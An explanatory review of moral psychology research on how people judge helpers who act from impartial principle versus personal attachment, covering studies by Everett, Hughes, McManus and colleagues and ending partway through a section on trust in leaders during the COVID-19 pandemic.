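# How people judge helpers motivated by impartial principle versus personal attachment

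## The question, the terms and the methods

Moral psychology is the study of how people form views about right, wrong and character. Some researchers in the field study how the motive behind a good deed changes what observers think of the person who did it. Much of this work compares help motivated by attachment to a particular person with help motivated by a general principle, such as doing as much good as possible for whoever needs it. Researchers have since asked related questions about robots and AI systems.

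Suppose two colleagues help a man who is recovering from an operation. Ruth drives him to the hospital every Tuesday for two months because she is fond of him. Daniel drives him every Thursday for the same two months because he has worked out that this is the most helpful way to spend a free afternoon. Both get him there on time. The patient would probably rather have Ruth as a friend, though it is not obvious why Daniel's motive should count against him. The patient might choose differently if asked which of them should run the hospital.

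The philosopher Bernard Williams gave this puzzle its best-known form in his essay "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976). A man can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. He saves her after reflecting that she is his wife and that morality permits a man in such a situation to save his wife. Williams remarked that this husband has "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough. Williams was arguing against moral theories that always demand an impartial justification, and he offered no data. But his remark implies a testable guess about how people react to a helper who reasons from principle.

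### Partiality, impartiality and two kinds of utilitarian

Partiality means giving more weight to the interests of people one is attached to than to those of others. In *The ethics of partiality*, Lange (2022) distinguishes partiality that morality permits from partiality that it requires. When partiality is only permitted, someone may give an evening to an old friend even if a stranger would have gained more, but would do nothing wrong by choosing the stranger. Partiality is required when there is a special obligation, a duty owed to a particular person because of a relationship, such as a parent's duty to a child. Neglecting that duty wrongs the person it is owed to. Lange holds that most people intuitively accept both the permissions and the duties. The difference between them matters in experiments because an observer who thinks a son was free to skip a visit to his mother will judge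 his absence more mildly than one who thinks he owed her the visit.

Special obligations can also demand a great deal. A parent may have to risk drowning to save their child from a river, when nobody would have to take that risk for a stranger, and a sister's need may come first even if a stranger's is more urgent. One objection is that these obligations disadvantage people outside the relationship. If A and B become close in a society of three, each gains a companion who will put them first, while C has no such companion and loses out whenever help runs short. Defenders of partiality reply that A and B now owe each other more without owing C any less. That is a fair answer about duties, but C may still notice that A and B help each other first.

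The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) takes up an analysis by the philosopher Bernard Gert, in which a person is impartial toward a group in some respect if which members gain or lose does not affect what the person does in that respect. So a person can be impartial only toward a particular group and in a particular respect. For example, a professor can treat her five children alike, and treat all the applicants for a job alike, while favouring her own children over everyone else's.

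The remaining two terms come from utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting each person's equally. Impartial beneficence is helping in the way that does the most good, whoever benefits. Instrumental harm is harming someone as a means to a greater good. A strict utilitarian accepts both, because only total well-being matters and harming one person will sometimes increase it. Other people can accept one without the other. *Impartial Beneficence* (Everett, 2023) gives the example of Kantian ethics, which may call for equal respect for all rational beings but still forbid using any of them as a mere means.

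For about two decades, psychologists studied utilitarian thinking mostly through sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to harm one person to save more. Caviola and Greene describe the two famous ones in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people approve of diverting it. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a bridge into its path, and most people disapprove of pushing him. In an impartiality dilemma, someone must choose between helping one person close to them and helping a greater number of strangers, and neither choice requires actively harming anyone.

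In the sacrificial research, people who approved of the sacrifice tended to score higher on psychopathy, which is surprising if approval reflects concern for the common good. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argued that these dilemmas mainly capture a willingness to harm. They built a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, to measure that willingness separately from concern for the common good. They began with 94 statements and asked eleven philosophers from rival schools to criticise them. They then gave a revised list of 77 to online participants and kept 960 of the participants for the analysis. To help cut the list to nine, they used factor analysis, a technique for finding which answers rise and fall together.

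Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. One of the five statements on impartial beneficence is that people "should not favor the well-being of people who are especially close to them". One of the four on instrumental harm is that it is sometimes "morally necessary for innocent people to die as collateral damage" if this saves more people overall.

Among those 960 participants the two halves of the scale correlated at 0.04, and among 282 others at 0.14. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one; 0.14 means that one score accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.) In the smaller sample the two attitudes also went with different traits and choices:

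| Correlation with | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Identification with all of humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Psychopathy | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Size of a hypothetical donation | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Calling it wrong to put oneself or one's country first | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Calling the sacrifice wrong in sacrificial dilemmas | −0.21 | −0.32 |

Among 81 people trained in moral philosophy, more than half of them graduate students, the correlation between the two halves was 0.75. Recruitment may explain some of this, because Kahane and colleagues deliberately approached institutes that lean toward utilitarianism and others that lean against it, and a sample with many people at both extremes tends to show a stronger correlation. Still, 0.75 is far above the 0.14 found among other people, who are more likely than philosophers to accept some parts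 of utilitarianism and not others.

The separation isn't perfect. As the table's last row shows, people who scored high on impartial beneficence were also somewhat more willing to accept the sacrifice, which Kahane and colleagues found puzzling. Of the beneficence items, three concern self-sacrifice (a leg, a kidney, spare money), one concerns the difference between harming and failing to help, and only one directly concerns favouring people who are close. A high scorer may therefore be someone who would give up a kidney but is still devoted to his family. The average on this half of the scale was about 3.7, below the midpoint, and only 16% of participants averaged 5 or more.

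### Four differences that studies often mix

Ruth and Daniel differ in more than their reasons, because Daniel also stopped to work something out. Experiments often have this problem. Helpers can differ in at least four ways: whom they help, what reason they give, how long they deliberate and what they gain.

Everett describes an impartiality dilemma that the psychologist J. S. Hughes used in 2017, in which a man can spend a weekend comforting his lonely mother or rebuilding homes for poor families. The two options differ in who gets help, how many people benefit and what kind of help they get. Unless the story gives a reason for the man's choice, readers have to guess at one. If he rebuilds homes, he may love humanity, or he may find it difficult to spend time with his mother.

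People can even help someone close to them for an impartial reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Brad Hooker's view that moral rules chosen on an impartial principle would leave wide room for partiality. One such rule is that parents should look after their own children. A father who followed that rule because it serves all children best would still feed his own child, as other fathers do. Williams's husband likewise saves the person a loving husband would save, and only his reasoning is odd. An experiment on whether people should help relatives or strangers therefore does not test Williams's remark, because a test would have to keep the recipient the same and change the helper's reason.

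People can just as easily mistake deliberation for principle. Someone may hesitate because he is weighing everyone's interests or because he would rather stay at home, while someone else may act at once on a principle she settled years ago. Personal gain can also make a motive harder to identify. A passenger who throws an injured man off a sinking lifeboat to keep it afloat saves himself as well as the others.

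### Judging the act and judging the person

The lifeboat example comes from research on the distinction between judging acts and judging people, which recurs throughout this subject. Many theories of moral judgment are act-centred, meaning they explain how people decide whether an act is right or wrong. In *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) argue that observers are often judging whether the person is good or bad, and treat the act as evidence.

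The best support for separating judgments of acts from judgments of character comes from cases in which the two differ. Participants in one experiment judged a man's violence toward his girlfriend to be a more immoral act than violence toward her cat, yet they thought the man who attacked the cat was more coldhearted and sadistic. Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum found the same split for acts that people approve of, in three studies reported in *When it takes a bad person to do the right thing*. Participants thought that throwing an injured man off a lifeboat was morally right, but they suspected the passengers who did it of selfish motives and thought less of their character. In another case, a hospital administrator buys equipment that will save many future patients instead of paying for one little boy's costly operation. Participants called the decision praiseworthy and principled but rated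 the administrator's character lower, and his apparent lack of empathy accounted for the lower ratings in the statistical analysis.

A person can consistently hold both views, because one is about what ought to happen and the other is about what sort of person can bring themselves to do it.

On the person-centred account, an act weighs heavily when it seems to reveal a lot about character. According to Uhlmann and colleagues, observers learn more from behaviour that is rare or extreme, decided on quickly and easily, or marked by real emotion or a willingness to make sacrifices, and less from a good deed that an ulterior motive could explain. Even a small request can matter a great deal. In a hypothetical hiring task, participants preferred paying one executive an extra $1 million in salary to hiring another who had asked for a $40,000 marble table. Deliberation and gain are both among these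 cues, and strict impartiality is unusual enough that it ought to count as one too, although this is an inference from the scale scores above.

Uhlmann and colleagues add that such judgments look like errors if only the act matters, but are reasonable for someone trying to find out whom to rely on. This argument is persuasive only to the extent that the cues are accurate. They cite research linking cruelty to animals to later antisocial behaviour, but their evidence on helpers who calculate concerns what observers perceive. Trustworthiness is whether a person or system deserves an observer's trust, and a study can measure that trust carefully without revealing anything about trustworthiness. Landy and Uhlmann (2018), in *Morality is Personal*, present evidence that results supporting the person-centred view replicate very well, though Uhlmann helped propose that view.

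### Vignettes, ratings and games

Most of the experiments use vignettes, short written stories with two or more versions. Typically each participant reads one version and the researcher compares the groups' averages. Some studies instead show the helpers side by side, which makes the contrast more obvious and perhaps exaggerates it. Vignettes are useful because the researcher can change a single detail, but small details affect people's judgments a good deal. Caviola and Greene report a study of the footbridge case in which 31% of people approved of pushing the man with one's hands, while 59% approved of dropping him through a trap door with a switch.

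After the story, participants rate the person in it. Character ratings measure how moral, warm or trustworthy the person seems, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Role suitability ratings measure how good a friend, spouse, boss or political leader the person would make. The role ratings are useful because general ratings can hide the purpose for which someone is being judged. For example, participants who thought poorly of the hospital administrator's character also rated him a better leader than a colleague who paid for the boy's operation.

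Participants have no money at stake when they give ratings, so some researchers add games played for money. In the trust game, the first player receives a sum, say £10, and may send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the second player decides how much to send back. With tripling, if the first player sends $x$ and gets back $y$, the first player ends with $10 - x + y$ and the second with $3x - y$. If the first player sends everything and the second returns half the tripled amount, both end with £15. But the second player may return nothing, so the first player gains by sending money only if more than a third of the tripled amount comes back. In studies of moral judgment, the first player learns beforehand how the second resolved a dilemma, and researchers use the amount sent as a measure of trust. This measure is imperfect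 because a generous person may send money without expecting any back. Asking the first player to predict the return helps separate trust from generosity.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get £3 each, and if both defect, they get £1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets £5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. A participant who cooperates is showing goodwill and also taking a risk on their partner's. Both games bear fairly directly on partner choice, the theory that moral judgments partly serve to select people who will be good to cooperate with. Still, a single round with a stranger for a few pounds is not much like a friendship.

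To compare results across all these measures, researchers use the effect size $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

By convention, a $d$ of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a random rating from the group with the higher average will exceed a random rating from the other group about 56% of the time at a $d$ of 0.2, 64% at 0.5 and 71% at 0.8. So even when an effect is large, many people judge the other way. The same $d$ can also occur anywhere on the scale. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a medium effect is a gap of 0.6, which could separate a helper who averages 5.8 out of 7 for moral character from one who averages 5.2. Participants would have rated the second helper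 as less moral than the first, but still rated both as good people.

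## Helpers who choose many strangers over one relative

Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018, *The costs of being consequentialist*) ran four studies with 2,086 participants to find out what people think of someone who puts many strangers before one relative. In one story, a grandmother named Susan has won $2,000 and can give it to her grandson, whose car needs fixing, or to a charity that will buy mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. In another, an engineer named Janet can spend a weekend keeping her lonely mother company or rebuilding houses for flood victims, much the same choice the man faces in Hughes's dilemma.

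In Study 1, some participants read that the woman helped her relative and cited her duties, while others read that she helped the strangers and cited bringing more happiness to more people. The reason therefore changed along with the recipient.

In the other three studies, participants judged somebody who had only expressed an opinion. They read about a woman called Amy, who faced similar choices (her $500 could go to her grandson or to a charity providing polio vaccinations). They then learned what another participant, "Person B", thought Amy should do, and rated Person B. Person B had not neglected anybody, but in Studies 2 and 3 the impartial Person B said bluntly that more happiness for more people was "more important than any duties she has to her grandson".

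The table gives the effect size $d$ for each rating in the impartiality dilemmas. A positive number means participants gave the higher rating to the person who favoured the relative, and "ns" marks a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

| Rating | Study 1 (192 people) | Study 2 (953) | Study 3 (485) | Study 4 (456) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 1.61 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Suitability as a spouse | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
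| Suitability as a friend | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Warmth | 0.81 | −0.03 (ns) | 0.19 (ns) | 0.11 (ns) |
| Competence | 0.25 (ns) | 0.06 (ns) | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Trustworthiness alone | 0.37 | – | – | – |
| Moral goodness alone | −0.02 (ns) | – | – | – |
| Morality and trustworthiness combined | – | 0.05 (ns) | 0.04 (ns) | 0.29 |

Loyalty shows the biggest gap in every study, but this is the least surprising result, because passing over one's mother for strangers is close to what "disloyal" means. The friend and spouse ratings are more informative, because participants could have thought that Janet let her mother down that weekend and still wanted her as a friend. On average, they rated her lower as a friend too.

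The gaps on all three ratings were widest in Study 1, perhaps because Susan and Janet passed over their own relatives, while Person B only gave an opinion about Amy's. Even in Study 1, the impartial woman's average rating as a friend was 5.05 out of 7, compared with 6.10 for the partial woman. The impartial person's average ratings for loyalty, friendship and marriage were at or above the midpoint of 4 in all four studies.

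### What did not fall

These results only partly support the claim that people distrust impartial helpers. In Study 1, participants rated the impartial woman as less trustworthy than the other woman (5.60 versus 6.02), but rated the two as equally moral. In the later studies, Everett and colleagues averaged the trust and morality ratings into one score because the two gave the same results. The combined score did not differ between the helpers in Studies 2 and 3, and was slightly lower for the impartial helper in Study 4 (5.06 versus 5.40).

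The games for money showed even less of a difference. In Study 2, each participant could send up to 30 cents to a partner, Person B, in a trust game that doubled whatever they sent. They sent an average of 18.5 cents to a partner who had favoured the relative and 18.6 cents to one who had favoured the strangers. In Study 3, participants played a prisoner's dilemma, and 72% cooperated with a partner who had favoured the relative and 71% with one who had favoured the strangers. The stakes were tiny, but they were enough for the same design to detect a difference in both games when Person B had approved of killing someone.

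Everett and colleagues suggest that two motives may have cancelled out. The participant was a stranger to Person B, and someone who gives strangers equal weight is a good partner for a stranger. Participants seem to have noticed this, because they expected the impartial partner to return slightly more of the money ($d$ = 0.19), but they did not send that partner more. Perhaps a vague unease about such a person held them back. If so, a game between people who know each other would show a preference for the partial partner. This is a guess, and the evidence from a simpler question is mixed. When Everett and colleagues asked which kind of partner participants would rather have played with, 53% chose the partial one in Study 2, which is no clear preference, and 62% did in Study 3.

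The ratings of motive are odder still. In Study 4 participants thought the person who sided with the charity had the more altruistic motives, by a wide margin ($d$ = 0.76), and saw no difference between the two people in how far strategy drove them. So they did not mark the impartial person down as a friend because they suspected a selfish reason. They gave the person credit for altruism and still preferred the other one as a friend. (Study 1 did find that the impartial woman seemed more "strategic", but its question lumped strategic motives together with reasoned ones, and people may well have been answering about the reasoning.)

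### Favouring strangers compared with accepting harm

Studies 2 to 4 also included sacrificial dilemmas. One was the footbridge case, and in another Amy could identify a life-saving vaccine only by running a fatal test on her lab assistants. Person B either approved of the sacrifice or rejected it. The next table gives the range of effect sizes across the three studies. A higher number means a bigger penalty for the person who put the greater good first.

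| Measure | Favouring many strangers over a relative | Accepting harm to save more people |
|---|---|---|
| Morality and trustworthiness | 0.04 to 0.29 | 0.74 to 1.49 |
| Warmth | −0.03 to 0.19 | 0.74 to 1.49 |
| Loyalty | 1.15 to 1.33 | 0.77 to 1.54 |
| Suitability as a friend | 0.39 to 0.58 | 0.77 to 1.35 |
| Suitability as a spouse | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.60 to 1.35 |
| Money sent in the trust game | none | 0.23 |
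| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 72% against 71% | 73% against 57% |

People who accepted harm were judged less favourably on every measure in Studies 2 and 3, and on most measures in Study 4. People who favoured strangers were judged less favourably mainly on measures of close relationships. Everett and colleagues explain that somebody who accepts harm for the greater good might hurt you, while somebody who is merely impartial might fail to help you, and people generally judge harming more severely than failing to help.

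Some of the contrast may be due to wording. In Studies 2 and 3, the impartial Person B acknowledged the duty to the grandson, whereas the Person B who approved of the killing mentioned no objection to it. In Study 4, Everett and colleagues removed the acknowledgements from every version. The morality penalty for accepting harm fell to 0.74, from 1.04 and 1.49 in the earlier studies, and the penalty for favouring strangers rose from almost nothing to 0.29. The penalties as a potential spouse were about the same size (0.60 for accepting harm and 0.67 for favouring strangers). Accepting harm still did more damage to moral reputation, but the gap was much smaller than in Study 3, so the Study 3 result is best cited alongside Study 4.

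### Empathy and good excuses

Hughes's *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017) reports a clearer moral penalty for impartiality than Everett and colleagues later found. Its four studies used both life-or-death and mundane stories. In three of them, participants rated both the impartial person and the impartial act as less moral than their partial counterparts. Everett and colleagues' participants rated the two people as equally moral in three studies out of four.

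Hughes traced the penalty to an inference about empathy. Participants thought someone who could pass over a loved one for strangers was less capable of compassion, and those who thought so most strongly also gave lower moral ratings. The same inference counted against the hospital administrator who put future patients before one little boy. It might also explain why the two sets of results differ. In Study 1 by Everett and colleagues, participants thought empathic, altruistic motives drove the impartial woman as much as the partial one. Her moral rating held up, as it should if an inferred lack of empathy is what lowers moral ratings. But her warmth rating still fell, so this can't be the whole explanation.

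Hughes found an exception in the fourth study. Participants judged it moral to breach a relationship obligation when the person had a strong alternative justification. Few people, for example, would think a surgeon a bad mother for missing her son's birthday to perform an emergency operation. So people treat a special obligation as a strong reason, but one that a good enough reason can override. On this view, many disputes about impartial helpers are about whether helping a larger number of strangers is a good enough reason, and people disagree about that in cases such as a lonely parent or a broken car.

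### One stranger against one relative

The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people should value distant strangers much as they value their families, and he gives away 40% of his income. When his mother developed Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than he could justify by his own arguments. In *What We Owe to Family*, McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) ask how people would have judged him if he had given that money to strangers instead. Giving to strangers looks especially admirable because he owes them nothing, but it looks less admirable if his mother goes without care.

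Their five studies strip the problem down. Only one stranger is in need, so the helper can't appeal to numbers. The relative is a distant one, often a cousin, whom the helper has not seen or spoken to in years, so the helper has no recent affection or favours to repay. In a typical story John notices a woman moving into a flat down the hall and helps her carry her furniture. She is either a stranger or his long-lost cousin. In other versions a stranger and the cousin are both moving in, and John helps one of them instead of the other. These were the average ratings of moral goodness in their Study 1, out of 7:

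| Who needed help | Helper chose the stranger | Helper chose the relative |
|---|---|---|
| Only that person | 6.27 | 6.07 |
| Both a stranger and a relative | 4.91 | 5.35 |

When only one person needs help, people give a helper slightly more credit for helping a stranger than for helping a relative ($d$ = 0.17). When both need it, they give less credit for helping the stranger ($d$ = 0.38). Comparing the table's columns shows that helpers lose credit whenever they leave someone out, about 0.7 points if it is the stranger and about 1.4 if it is the relative.

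In this reversal, the penalty for passing over a relative is better supported than the extra credit for helping a stranger. The penalty appeared in all five studies, with effect sizes between 0.35 and 0.64 for moral goodness. The extra credit appeared clearly only in the first two. In similar stories in the other three, it was too small to distinguish from chance, although it did appear when McManus and his co-authors pooled all the results.

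Trustworthiness ratings also fell in these studies, by 0.43 to 0.83, and each time they fell more than ratings of moral goodness. This appears to conflict with the flat trust scores that Everett and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that the helpers differed in how much extra good they did by choosing strangers. Somebody who sends $500 to vaccinate children does much more good than they would by helping their grandson, and participants may have weighed that against neglecting him. John does no more good by helping someone else move a sofa than he would by helping his cousin. If this explanation is right, helpers lose trust by turning away from a relative but can regain it by doing more good. Neither set of studies tested this by varying the number of strangers.

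### Obligation as the explanation

McManus et al. explain both halves of the reversal by obligation. People think John owes something to his cousin and little or nothing to a stranger. If he helps the stranger when only she needs help, he does more than he has to and earns extra credit. If he helps her instead of his cousin, he leaves a duty unmet. If McManus et al. are right, then among people who help nobody, those who neglect a relative should look worse than those who neglect a stranger.

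People judged John more harshly for ignoring a relative than for ignoring a stranger in each of the three studies that tested this. In these versions, he stayed in his flat and played video games instead of helping. In Study 4, his average rating for moral goodness, on a scale from 1 to 9, was 4.80 if he had ignored a stranger and 4.28 if he had ignored a relative. When he helped the stranger instead of the relative, he scored 5.80. So people consider more than the neglected duty, and they rate a man much better if he neglects his cousin to help somebody else than if he does so to play video games.

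Study 5 tested the obligation account further by changing what the helper owed. A professor called Debbie has time to advise only one of two students about graduate school, a stranger or her cousin's daughter. A professor has duties to all her students, so the account predicts that people will now judge her less favourably for choosing the relative, and they did. Participants rated her moral goodness at an average of 4.65 out of 7 when she chose the stranger and 4.30 when she chose the relative ($d$ = 0.28). They also trusted her more when she chose the stranger, and thought she had better met her obligations. A general preference for people who put family first would not produce these results.

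A rival explanation is that people simply dislike surprising behaviour, since most of us would help a cousin first. McManus et al. tested this by asking how typical and how expected each act was. After they controlled for these answers, judgments of obligation still helped predict the moral ratings, and did so better than the other measures.

The obligation ratings had a weakness, because participants gave them after learning whom the helper had chosen, on a scale from completely violated to completely fulfilled. Someone who already disliked John's choice might therefore have decided that he must have broken an obligation. McManus, Mason and Young (2021) make this criticism in *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations*. Two of them had co-written the earlier work, and the three ran two new experiments with 1,310 people to fix the problem.

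This time participants read the first half of a story and rated the strength of the helper's obligation from 0 to 100. They then learned what the helper did and rated her character. In one story, Bella is sitting on a crowded subway train when two injured women on crutches get on. One is a stranger and the other is a sister Bella has not seen in years. Bella gives one of them her seat. Different groups compared strangers with siblings, strangers with cousins, and cousins with siblings.

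| Choice | Obligation to each (0–100) | Character if the helper chose the more distant person | Character if the helper chose the closer person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger or sibling | 25 and 43 | 59 | 69 |
| Stranger or cousin | 25 and 38 | 64 | 68 |
| Cousin or sibling | 42 and 48 | 60 | 68 |

The obligations rise with closeness, as expected, although even an estranged sister scores below 50. The penalties for choosing the more distant person don't follow the obligations closely. People penalised a helper more for choosing a cousin over a sibling than for choosing a stranger over a cousin, even though they saw only a small difference between what she owes a cousin and a sibling. The comparison is rough, because different people made the two sets of judgments.

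The closest test of the account is whether people who see a bigger difference in obligation also see a bigger difference in character, as they should if obligation explains the ratings. They did when the helper had to choose between two people, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.39 across the five groups in the two experiments. When only one person needed help, the correlations were close to zero, although McManus and colleagues had predicted a relationship. By these figures, obligation explains between 2% and 15% of the variation between people in the penalty for passing over a relative. The small bonus for helping a lone stranger still needs an explanation.

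The second experiment also examined why people think a sister deserves more than a cousin. When the helper had to choose, participants' judgments of obligation barely correlated with their estimates of genetic relatedness. The judgments correlated well with participants' guesses about how often each woman would help Bella in future, at 0.51 when the relatives were estranged and 0.60 when they were like best friends. Participants gave all these answers at the same time, so the correlations don't show which came first. But friendship clearly changes the obligation. When the stories described a cousin as practically a best friend, the average obligation toward her when she alone needed help rose from 44 to 71.

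### Giving to people far away

In practice, these dilemmas come up most often in charitable giving. Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to use evidence to find out how to do the most good, and its supporters often recommend giving to health charities in poor countries before local causes. In *Biased benevolence*, Law, Campbell and Gaesser (2021) tested how people judge such choices. When helping distant people meant that closer ones went without the same resources, participants judged the help less morally acceptable, even though it achieved more. In a 2019 preprint of the paper, Law and colleagues also reported that participants viewed help for close and for distant people favourably when helping one group did not take resources from the other. This matches the case in which John has only one neighbour to help.

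Law and colleagues found that participants thought a helper who passed over closer people had poorer relationships, and then cooperated less with that helper. Everett and colleagues found no such drop in their earlier trust game and prisoner's dilemma, possibly because those games paired anonymous strangers, who had no relationship with their partner to worry about. Given this disagreement, it is too early to say that people treat impartial helpers as well as anyone else when something is at stake.

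McManus et al. suggest that people who promote this kind of giving describe the good a donation does for strangers without drawing attention to what the donor's family or friends lose by it. This suggestion fits their results, although a donor whose relative needs the money will still notice the loss.

### Do people simply prefer those who agree with them?

In the four studies by Everett and colleagues, most participants would themselves have chosen the relative (63%, 70%, 79% and 85%). So perhaps the impartial person got lower ratings just for holding the minority view.

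Disagreement with the impartial choice probably explains only a little of the effect. Everett and colleagues adjusted their main analyses for how wrong each participant thought the impartial option was, and the gaps in loyalty, friendship and marriage remained. More persuasively, about 83% of participants in Study 2 sided with the grandson who needed his car fixed, but only 55% sided with the lonely mother. If people were just rewarding agreement, the penalty should have nearly vanished in the story about the mother, yet the results for the two stories were consistent. Disagreement would also be expected to lower ratings on every measure, but participants mostly did not mark the impartial person down for moral goodness or warmth, and in two of the studies they thought that person would make the better political leader.

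People's own values do affect how they judge helpers, however. In the prisoner's dilemma, only participants who had themselves rejected the greater-good option cooperated less with partners who accepted it. McManus et al. found that the more people valued family and returning favours, the more differently they judged a helper who chose a relative and one who chose a stranger.

It is less clear whether believing in impartial beneficence closes that gap. In *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 1,716 Americans and found that people who endorse the principle spread their concern more evenly across relationships, both in how much care they think people should show and in how much they blame those who fail to show it. McManus and colleagues, however, found that people who scored higher on impartial beneficence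 thought that people owe more to strangers, but often that they owe more to relatives as well, so the gap hardly changed. They suggest that the principle might narrow the gap when the help can be divided, as money can. Bella could not divide the seat, so a believer in impartial beneficence may still expect her to give it to a sister.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from online participants, and both papers by McManus and his co-authors studied only people in the United States. McManus et al. expect the penalty for passing over family to be larger in cultures that put duties to relatives above general justice. They also suspect that the bonus for helping a lone stranger is partly a Western habit, and that such help might look wasteful where people have less to spare. McManus et al. also describe cross-cultural work by Marshall and colleagues on the obligations themselves. Older children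 and adults in the cultures tested so far think people owe more to family than to others, while young children seem to think people owe everyone the same help.

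## Why impartiality counts against a friend but not a leader

Everett and colleagues also asked how good a boss or political leader (specifically, President of the United States) each person would make. The impartial person did much better in these roles than as a friend or spouse. The table gives the average ratings out of 7 in the impartiality dilemmas. A positive $d$ again means a higher rating for the person who favoured the relative.

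| Role and person | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss: favoured the relative | 5.33 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 4.86 |
| Boss: favoured the strangers | 5.33 | 4.70 | 4.66 | 4.68 |
| $d$ for boss | 0.00 (ns) | 0.04 (ns) | 0.28 | 0.13 (ns) |
| Leader: favoured the relative | 4.53 | 4.08 | 4.50 | 4.16 |
| Leader: favoured the strangers | 5.13 | 4.46 | 4.51 | 4.43 |
| $d$ for leader | −0.42 | −0.26 | 0.00 (ns) | −0.16 (ns) |

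Participants thought the impartial person would make the better president in Studies 1 and 2, but saw no clear difference in Studies 3 and 4. In his later review, Everett writes that people who endorse impartial beneficence seem worse friends but better political leaders. The claim about leaders is too strong when just two of the four studies support it, though the other two are only weak evidence against it. In Studies 3 and 4, only about 230 people judged an impartiality dilemma, so each study had roughly an even chance of detecting an advantage as small as the one in Study 2. Averaged across the four studies, weighted by size, the impartial person's advantage as a leader is about 0.2, much smaller than the same person's penalty as a friend.

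The pattern is clearer if we follow each person across the roles. In Study 1, the partial woman's average fell from 6.10 as a friend to 5.33 as a boss and 4.53 as a president. The impartial woman's average stayed between 4.90 and 5.33 in every role, including spouse. The other three studies show much the same thing. So participants thought that partiality was valuable in a friend and worth little in a president, while they rated the impartial person about equally for everything. (Each participant rated one person in all four roles, one after another, which may have encouraged them to think about how the roles differ.)

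The role also affected how people judged someone who accepted killing one person to save more. In Studies 2 and 3, the penalty for accepting the killing was 1.00 and 1.35 for a friend, but only 0.22 and 0.49 for a president. In Study 4, participants saw no clear difference between someone who accepted the killing and someone who rejected it, either as a boss or as a president.

### Whether the helper's concern will include you

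Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to what people expect from each relationship. Friends and spouses expect to come first when they need help, and someone who denies having any special obligations can't promise them that. People expect a political leader to make the public better off, which partly means not favouring herself or her family. On this account, observers judge whether a person's concern will include them, which depends on their relationship to that person.

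Suppose Helen has ten hours to help ten people, including her brother Tom. If she is impartial, each of them gets one hour. If she is partial and gives Tom five hours, the other nine get about 33 minutes each.

Tom is judging Helen as a sister, and her impartiality costs him four hours. He would have to be unusually high-minded not to mind.

If Helen were a minister, she would have public money to distribute instead of hours. A voter knows he isn't her brother, so he is in the position of the other nine people. Each of them gains only 27 minutes from her impartiality, because they share what Tom loses. In a real country, millions of people would share it. This would explain why impartiality counts heavily against a friend but helps a leader only a little. The example leaves out some of the harm that favouritism does in public office. If Helen put Tom in charge of the water supply and he was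 bad at the job, everyone would suffer.

A manager is harder to judge, because an employee may not know whether he will be one of her favourites. If all ten people have an equal chance of being the favourite, each can expect

$$\frac{1}{10} \times 5 + \frac{9}{10} \times \frac{5}{9} = 1 \text{ hour}$$

from a partial manager, which is exactly what an impartial manager would give. An employee in this position has no reason to prefer either manager, unless he dislikes the gamble. This fits the boss ratings, which were nearly equal in three of the four studies. He would have a clear preference if he learned that Tom worked in the same office.

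Participants presumably don't do this arithmetic, and they may not be thinking about their own share at all. They may instead have views about what each role requires, and judge whether the person would meet those requirements. This would explain why McManus et al.'s participants thought less of the professor who favoured a relative, even though none of them stood to gain from her advice. Everett and colleagues also cite work by Berman and colleagues, who found that people don't generally expect donors to give where the money does most good, but do expect this of someone in a position of responsibility, such as a political leader.

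The two explanations usually predict the same judgments, because the duties of public office mostly protect people with no personal connection to the office-holder. They also do so in some mixed cases. A patient may want her own doctor to fight for her treatment and still want the official who runs the waiting list to treat everyone alike. The hospital administrator who refused to pay for one boy's operation had a role like the official's, which may be why people rated him well as a leader.

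The explanations come apart when a leader's impartiality would cost the observer something.

### Trust in leaders during the pandemic

Everett and Colombatto, with 35 co-authors, used cases of this kind from the COVID-19 pandemic in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021). This was a registered report, which means the journal accepted the researchers' plan before they collected the data. In November and December 2020 they recruited people in 22 countries on six continents, and kept 23,929 of them after the first exclusions.

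The five dilemmas came from real public debates. Two were about impartial beneficence, specifically whether protective equipment or a new medicine should go first to citizens of the country that made it or wherever in the world it would do the most good. The other three were about instrumental harm: whether younger patients should have priority for scarce ventilators, whether governments should consider lifting lockdowns for the sake of overall well-being, and whether everyone should have to carry a tracking device. Partiality here meant that a leader put fellow citizens first, not relatives.

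Each participant imagined that the mayor of a major city in their region had taken one side and given a reason. Participants then rated how trustworthy the mayor was and how likely they would be to trust the mayor's advice on other issues. Everett and Colombatto averaged the two ratings.

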